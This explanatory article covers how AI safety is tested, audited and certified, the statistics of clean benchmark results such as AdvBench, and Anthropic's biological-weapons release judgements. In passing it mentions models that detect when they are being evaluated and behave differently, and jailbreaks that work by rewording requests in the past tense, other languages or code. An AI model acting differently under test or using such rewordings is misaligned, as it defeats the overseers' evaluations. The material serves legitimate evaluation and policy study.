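# How Regulators Evaluate and Certify AI Safety, and What Voluntary Tests Can Show

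## Safety tests, audits, certificates and legal duties

An AI safety evaluation tests how an artificial intelligence system might cause harm, either because somebody misuses it or because it goes wrong on its own. Companies that build general-purpose AI (chatbots, coding agents and other systems that can do many different tasks) have run these evaluations voluntarily for several years and publish some of the results when they release a new model. Some laws already require developers to assess their most capable models and publish the methods they use, and Illinois also requires an outside evaluator. Several bills would let a government hold back a model that fails.

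A safety test shows how one version of a system performed on certain tasks under one set of conditions, but laws usually require something broader, such as that a product be acceptably safe or that its maker take reasonable care. The central problem of AI certification is whether the narrow test result can support the broader claim. People make this harder by using "tested", "audited" and "certified" almost interchangeably, though the words refer to different acts by different parties.

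### Model and product, capability and safeguard

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People nearly always use models as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

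*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that software components that are safe individually can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Similarly, a passenger lift whose motor passed every factory test may still be dangerous because a fitter wired the door sensor wrongly, while a good brake can make up for a poor motor. Attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is the AI, but testers have mostly examined AI and ordinary computer systems separately. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on attacking AI, all of which described an attack on an AI component, and 69 on attacking ordinary computer systems, none of which did. The AI papers also left out standard stages of a security test, such as scanning and vulnerability analysis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes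 that an assessment has to cover the system as configured, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

Tests also differ in purpose. A capability test measures what a system can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through work with a pathogen. A safeguard test assumes the system has such a capability and checks whether refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring contain it. Many developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Bengio and colleagues report that these frameworks commonly call for evaluating capabilities before any safeguards are in place and assessing the remaining risk afterwards.

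The two sorts of test support different arguments for release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes these as two kinds of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that because the model does badly on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and needs no special protection. Once the model does well on those tasks, this argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show that its safeguards work.

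Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This makes a regulator's job harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) observes that large exercises in attacking safeguards have produced many results, but that the field has no systematic way to turn them into risk estimates. A count of successful attacks in a contest doesn't show how many real attackers would try or how long they would keep trying.

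Neither kind of test establishes how a system will behave when nobody is attacking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt the task. Such tendencies are even harder to measure when a model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues find that this ability, called evaluation awareness, has become more common.

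### From a test to a licence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every AI model. It is like a test in which every new lift carries the same series of loads up and down while an engineer records whether it stops level with the floor. Benchmark results allow models to be compared, but they cover only what is in the set.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully. The practice comes from computer security, where a red team acts as the attacker. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour under a stated procedure and scoring rule. Unlike a benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing, but their findings vary with who they are, how many rounds they get and what tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team finding no risk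 does not mean the risk is low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

Unlike a faulty lift door, which an engineer can replace, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. For over a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool image-recognition software, but they have made little progress against them. A developer who learns of such a fault may only be able to build protections around it.

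In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer met stated requirements or commitments. (Some writers also call internal reviews audits.) A lift auditor, for example, may only read the maintenance log to check that inspections took place when the rules required them. An AI auditor may likewise run no tests and check only that the company did what it promised in its safety framework. If the framework is weak, the company can pass the audit even though its model is unsafe.

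Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation under the term. In product law, conformity assessment usually means the procedure a maker has to complete before selling a product. That procedure can end in certification, in which an authorised body formally states that a product, such as a lift, meets a defined standard. The StandardsPortal *Glossary*, a US reference on product standards, describes accreditation as a third party's formal attestation that a testing or certifying organisation is competent to do its particular job. A licence is a permission that the authority granting it can withdraw. Without one, the owner may not run the lift, even if it is certified.

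Conformity assessment is difficult to apply to AI, partly because an AI product can change after it is certified. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that conformity assessment is meant to ensure that products have the required characteristics and that these stay consistent from one product to the next. An AI developer can retrain a model or loosen a filter without changing the product's name, and the certificate then describes an earlier version. The institutions that check AI are also new. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

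### Fixed numbers and open words

A certificate is only as informative as the requirement behind it, and legal requirements take two broad forms, which legal theorists call rules and standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with driving. A rule might forbid speeds above 70 miles per hour, while a standard might tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. The rule lets drivers know in advance what they may do, and enforcing it is nearly mechanical. But it also forbids some harmless driving, allows some dangerous driving, goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. The standard adapts to fog and to new kinds of car, but drivers are less certain what it allows, and officials have to judge each case.

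For AI, the same choice ranges from a specific rule, such as "evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities, following this protocol", to a broad principle, such as "the system should be safe and secure", with many options in between. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with open principles under close supervision, then moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives out of line with the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed ones. The last assumption matters a lot because a regulator without expert staff can judge very little, so Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build up that expertise urgently.

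Most numbers in AI laws don't set a level of safety. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and covers only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Such thresholds only roughly identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Computation is a proxy for capability, as Schuett and colleagues note, and capability is a proxy for risk. Other figures define a catastrophe (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the recent state laws) or set the deadline for reporting an incident. None of these numbers limits how often a model may behave harmfully. Companies' own frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk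 either, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

The requirement for safety itself therefore tends to be written in open-ended terms, and negligence law shows how such terms work. A business that injures somebody generally has to pay if it failed to take reasonable care, which is more than minimal care and less than extraordinary care. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. No statute sets the number of minutes the store has to mop it up. A court could look at how fast other stores do it, but the average would not decide the case, because reasonableness is a judgement about how people ought to behave.

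Courts judge people's care against what they expect of other people, but it is unclear what standard should apply to a decision made by software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises this question and leaves it open. Where human and AI performance can both be measured, as in reading medical scans, a regulator could require the AI to at least match human performance. No single score allows that comparison for a general-purpose agent that both books travel and edits a company's database. A test result can be good evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive by itself.

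### Before release and after harm

The law can require measures before release, such as licences, safety cases and insurance. It can also act after something goes wrong, through measures such as fines, orders to withdraw a product, and tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured. Schuett and colleagues don't favour either approach and expect regulators to need a combination.

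A check before release can prevent a disaster that no payment could make good, but only if the test reveals the danger, and it delays harmless products along with harmful ones. Liability does not require anyone to predict the failure, because the court considers an injury that has already happened. But the victim has to show that somebody's fault caused the injury, and a company cannot pay in full if the damages exceed its assets. Tests run before release may later be used in court as evidence that the company was careful, or that it knew about a fault and released the model anyway.

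Four questions help apply these distinctions to a particular law, incident or proposal. Did the test cover a model or a finished product, a capability or a safeguard, and under what conditions? Does the law set a numerical threshold or an open standard, or does it only require the company to publish a document? Who checks: the developer, a private firm that the developer pays, or the state? And what happens on failure? For the lift, an accredited inspector tests the installed machine against a written specification, and a lift that fails stays out of service. For AI, at least one of the answers is usually missing or disputed.

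### From voluntary promises to binding rules

The present arrangements are only a few years old. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models, but the first measures were less strict. In July, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, leading US developers made voluntary commitments that included testing their systems before release. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no existing system had then reached.

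Governments also began to build their own testing capacity. In November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the United Kingdom turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up an institute of the same name inside NIST. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Companies have kept such promises unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments in which Anthropic received the best grade, a B–, and the other leading laboratories received a C or worse.

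California's S.B. 1047, the first attempt at a strict American law, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security". President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The institutes survived but dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

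The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice followed in 2025 to explain what its broadly worded duties mean for general-purpose models. California passed a lighter law, S.B. 53, in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act was signed that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. CSIS finds the same core duties in all of them: to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. In the United States, the stricter proposals failed, and the laws that passed resemble what the large developers were already doing. Much of the new law therefore makes voluntary practices mandatory without changing what the tests can detect. The federal government has not made them mandatory, and its June 2026 order created only a voluntary way for companies to give it early access to their models.

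## What a clean benchmark result proves

AdvBench is a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, such as a request for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. It dates from 2023 and remains one of the most widely cited tests of whether a chatbot refuses. Suppose a tester puts each request to a model once and gets no harmful answer. The company can truthfully report zero failures in 520 attempts, but that result is compatible with many different harm rates. (The harm rate here is the probability that one request of this kind produces a harmful answer.)

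### Zero failures in 520 trials

The model answers any one request harmlessly with probability 1 − p, where p is the true harm rate. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for the next, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model responds harmfully to 1 in 100 requests, the probability that it gives no harmful responses in a 520-request test is only 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At 1 in 1,000, the probability is 59%, so the model would get a clean result more often than not. At 1 in 10,000, it is 95%, and a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate.

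| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts that bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% | 299,572 |

If the accepted limit is below the rate in the first column, the percentages are the chances of false certification, meaning the probability that an unsafe model passes. This differs from the probability that a model that passed is unsafe, which also depends on what share of the tested models are unsafe.

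We can solve the same formula for p to find the harm rates that a clean result makes implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading about an operation that has had no complications so far in a series of more than 30 patients.

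For AdvBench, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, about 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound is informative but loose. A service that received a million such requests a day could give more than 5,000 harmful answers and still be within it.

### Weighing a safe model against an unsafe one

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how far to change its mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses this by comparing the hypothesis that the model has an elevated harm rate p with the hypothesis that its rate is acceptable. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half of p because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim.

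The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean result on n prompts, it is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety.

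A regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be an unsafe one (a harm rate of 1 in 100) or a safe one (1 in 200). A clean AdvBench result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability that the model is the unsafe one from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

The number of prompts needed to shift the odds by a given factor is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 1,386 at 1 in 1,000 and 13,862 at 1 in 10,000. Any limit on benchmark size therefore sets a harm rate below which a clean result cannot shift the odds by that factor. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, which puts the boundary for halving the odds at roughly 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that the field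 should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on the number of trials and on the scoring rule. A large developer with automated graders may be able to run more than 100,000 trials. OpenAI researchers checked about 700,000 real conversation turns in one study of GPT-5.4. With that many independent trials, the boundary would move to around 1 in 500,000, though distinct harmful requests are much harder to collect than conversations. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers finds a higher harm rate, which can bring a category back into the range where testing works. Kaur doesn't claim that help with chemical or biological weapons falls below the boundary, because the rates for such harms are contested and mostly unmeasured.

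Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would. At that rate, both results point towards the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model should give about five harmful answers. One harmful answer in 520 counts against a model only if the suspected rate is below about 1 in 375. A clean result still carries more weight than that failure until the suspected rate falls below about 1 in 750, when the failure outweighs it.

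### How the cost of a mistake sets the size of the test

The regulator still has to decide how far a clean result must lower the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur derives this from a loss ratio, L, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model minimizes the expected loss when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. To lower the odds to that level, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(L × starting odds).

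A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe, needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. AdvBench has too few prompts even for the 1 in 100 rate.

The starting odds matter as much as the costs. If the same regulator begins by thinking the model is ten times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, 458 prompts are enough at 1 in 100, so AdvBench is large enough. If the regulator begins at 100 to 1, the formula requires no test. A developer and its critics would choose very different starting odds, so a law using this method would have to specify who chooses them and on what evidence.

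*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on the statistics of events that haven't happened yet, warns that using the 95% upper bound in a decision as a cautious stand-in for the harm rate can backfire, and recommends openly stating one's prior beliefs instead. For instance, a regulator using upper bounds would treat a model with a clean result on 520 prompts as about four times as dangerous as one with a clean result on 2,100, when the only known difference is the length of the test.

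### Eight test sets at assumed harm rates

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published test sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed at 1 in 1,000. At that lower rate, an unsafe model would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 12% of the time on the largest of the eight.

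Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. If a new version halved the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a standard significance test on AdvBench results would detect the improvement only 23% of the time. The chance would be 19% with HarmBench, a similar set of 400 prompts, and 59% with the largest set. A tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to reach the conventional 80%. Rankings of models that differ by half a percentage point on AdvBench therefore mostly reflect noise.

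The audit used only the size of each benchmark and tested no models. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight benchmarks, based on sparse published estimates that the paper calls "defensible rather than authoritative". A false certification figure means little for two of them because they don't count harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge about safety. Despite these limitations, the arithmetic holds. A few hundred independent prompts from any benchmark can provide useful evidence about harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 100, but very little about harms at 1 in 10,000.

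### Why 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

All these figures depend on the prompts being independent, and AdvBench's are not. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that its creators wrote 50 harmful requests themselves. They then repeatedly showed five examples to a language model without safety training and asked it for ten more.

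AdvBench's prompts are repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar they are in wording and meaning. More than 45% were nearly identical to another prompt in the set, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also said that many of the prompts differ only superficially.

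A second refusal of nearly the same request adds little evidence. In the extreme case, 520 prompts might fall into 52 groups of ten, with the model treating every prompt in a group alike. The tester would then have only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to nearly 6%.

Real cases lie in between, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for them. If groups average m prompts and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), the effective sample size is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends reporting the exact interval alongside one from a model that allows the harm rate to vary between groups.

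Kaur's correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and measured values can be much higher. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task in a pilot. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests advice on industrial maintenance rather than safety, has groups of about 45 questions built on the same rule. The correlation within a group is around 0.9, so the benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions, one-fortieth of its nominal size. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped prompts by meaning and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, based on four sets of attacks on two small models. If AdvBench were in the same range, its prompts would amount to between 93 and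 400 independent trials.

A clean result makes it harder to correct for correlated outcomes, because a tester cannot estimate a correlation when every outcome is the same. The tester has to estimate it from another model that sometimes fails, or assume a pessimistic value.

Putting each prompt to the model only once can also miss harmful answers, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request one time but answer it the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five openly available models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers generated 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.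 For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% (one request) to 18%.

Sampling more answers reveals more about the prompts in the set but doesn't add new prompts, so a report has to count prompts and answers separately. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 answers in all, and reported that four prompts had led to a harmful answer. From this a reader can work out that between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in five. A reader can't work out the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. In a preliminary review of nine developers' disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

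### From test prompts to real use

Even 100,000 independent prompts would establish a harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever someone asks about the past ("how did people make…") and the benchmark contains no such questions. The model could get a perfect score and still fail in use as often as people phrase requests that way. To draw conclusions about real use from the test, the tester needs a linking assumption about how the test prompts relate to the ones people will send.

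The example is plausible, since published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in code. Rewording a request can also draw a harmful answer when nobody intends an attack. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each StrongREJECT request 25 times. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. For one paraphrase, the estimate was 19%.

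Kaur tested whether benchmark prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A clean benchmark result is therefore evidence about a narrow range of what people type.

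Kaur acknowledges that this comparison is limited. LMSYS-Chat-1M consists mostly of ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks ought to look different from requests for recipes and homework help. The benchmark may still resemble what real attackers send, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison also measures textual distance rather than a rate of harm, so it casts doubt on the linking assumption without showing how wrong it is or in which direction.

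OpenAI has tried to measure directly how test results relate to a model's behavior after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the harmful replies, and the researchers compared that count with what happened after release. They assumed that people would use the new model much as they had used the old one.

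The study includes a real counterpart to the clean AdvBench result, from OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts. In actual use, extremist output across these models rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The test results reflected none of these changes. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of each change, but its prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, less than a third of the actual rate.

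Williams and colleagues measured between 4 and 110 harmful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 across nine categories of prohibited content. These figures aren't directly comparable with a harm rate on AdvBench, because most messages in ordinary use don't ask for anything harmful. The harm rate in ordinary use depends on how often people make dangerous requests and how often the model complies, and a benchmark can help estimate only the second.

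Simulation also has limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but in the worst case for GPT-5.4 the true rate was 21 times the prediction. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI presents it as a complement to red-teaming. Its accuracy also depends on private data. When the researchers used a public collection of older conversations, as an outside auditor would have to, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still informative, which matters if a regulator wants someone other than the developer to do the checking.

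### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Telling a safe model from an unsafe one with a fixed list of prompts takes many trials because the two behave almost identically. If one fails once in 1,000 prompts and the other once in 2,000, both pass nearly every prompt. A procedure that makes their behavior differ more needs far fewer trials.

Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Two failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of 81. Three cut them by a factor of 729, which is more than enough for the regulator with a loss ratio of 100 and even starting odds.

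How much evidence a failed campaign provides also depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than one failure of the better procedure. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence of which kind of model it faced. An attack success rate reported alone therefore isn't enough to determine how much evidence a failed attack provides, and there are other doubts about whether such rates are valid measures.

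The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would take work to obtain. To measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a reference model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how their procedures perform against them. By the logic of the rule of three, a team would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 campaigns against the reference model to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 90%. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone must first decide which models are acceptable. If the model under test behaves differently because it detects the test, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than even a well-measured success rate would suggest.

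Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information shared with the first. Kaur expects that counting every message as a trial will be the most common way to misuse the framework in the developer's favour.

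Kaur writes that tests could show more about rare harms if there were a way to draw out failures in which the effort required grows more slowly than the harm's rarity. Angell and colleagues offer a method that partly does this. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers often lack. It also gives the probability of harm only for particular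 prompts and doesn't show which prompts people will send.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten riskiest, and extend it to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt in a much larger untested set. Their misuse forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Overall, about a third of their forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a regulator. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same source.

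## A company's own red-teaming and its decision to release

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, most of them in a laboratory, so counting a chatbot's harmful answers to single prompts shows little about whether its help would enable someone to succeed. Companies that worry about this risk run a wider set of tests and then decide for themselves whether to release the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this decision for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It explains its reasons in system cards, long documents that accompany each new model and describe the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests that informed the decision.

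### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines two levels of dangerous chemical and biological (CB) ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes CB-2 as a well-resourced team using the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

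Neither definition contains a number. Both also appear in a second framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, so the process is no longer purely voluntary. But the laws that make companies publish such frameworks let the companies word the thresholds themselves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. This is mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The classification of Opus 5.5 therefore depends in large part on the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

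Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the same program with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work have to apply for access to Mythos.

### What the testers measured

Mythos 5.1 mostly scored high on tests of knowledge about known weapons. It got 0.81 and 0.87 in two long exercises on planning how to acquire a dangerous virus, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It got 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images, while human experts averaged 0.22. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would slip past the screening done by companies that sell synthetic DNA and still assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.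 Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grader may pass designs that wouldn't work in a laboratory and reject some that might.

A model can answer many virology questions correctly and still be a poor assistant, so Anthropic also had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped. The scale ran from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Because the three chemists disagreed so much, the result depends heavily on whom the company invited.

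A tabletop exercise came closest to what CB-2 describes. An outside group, Frontier Design, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had the model, so the exercise didn't test that opinion.

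In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these cards, quotes the results of a later exercise with Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 considered their task impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

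The human exercises mostly used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, because the finished model tends to refuse such work, and testing it would understate its abilities. The earlier version is the right one for estimating what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. It still sometimes refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

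### From scores to a verdict

None of these scores was decisive. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model has crossed CB-1, so it treats its strongest models as if they have. Its case for releasing them depends on safeguards, including filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against model theft. With these in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

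For CB-2, the company still argues that the model lacks the ability. It found that Mythos 5.1 has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, misjudges how certain it should be and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. Red-teamers caught errors of a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading weapons scientist, but they don't define a cut-off. However, Frontier Design concluded from its exercise that generalists with the model largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. That is compatible with the company's position on CB-2, since a specialist in plant disease is not one of the world's few leading experts on weapons, though a more cautious assessor could have read the same results as a warning.

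The margin has also narrowed. In June 2026 the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 called the verdict on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later verdicts have relied on comparisons between models. In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk of this kind than Mythos 5. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and only modest differences between that model and Opus 5.5, but several modest changes can add up to a large one.

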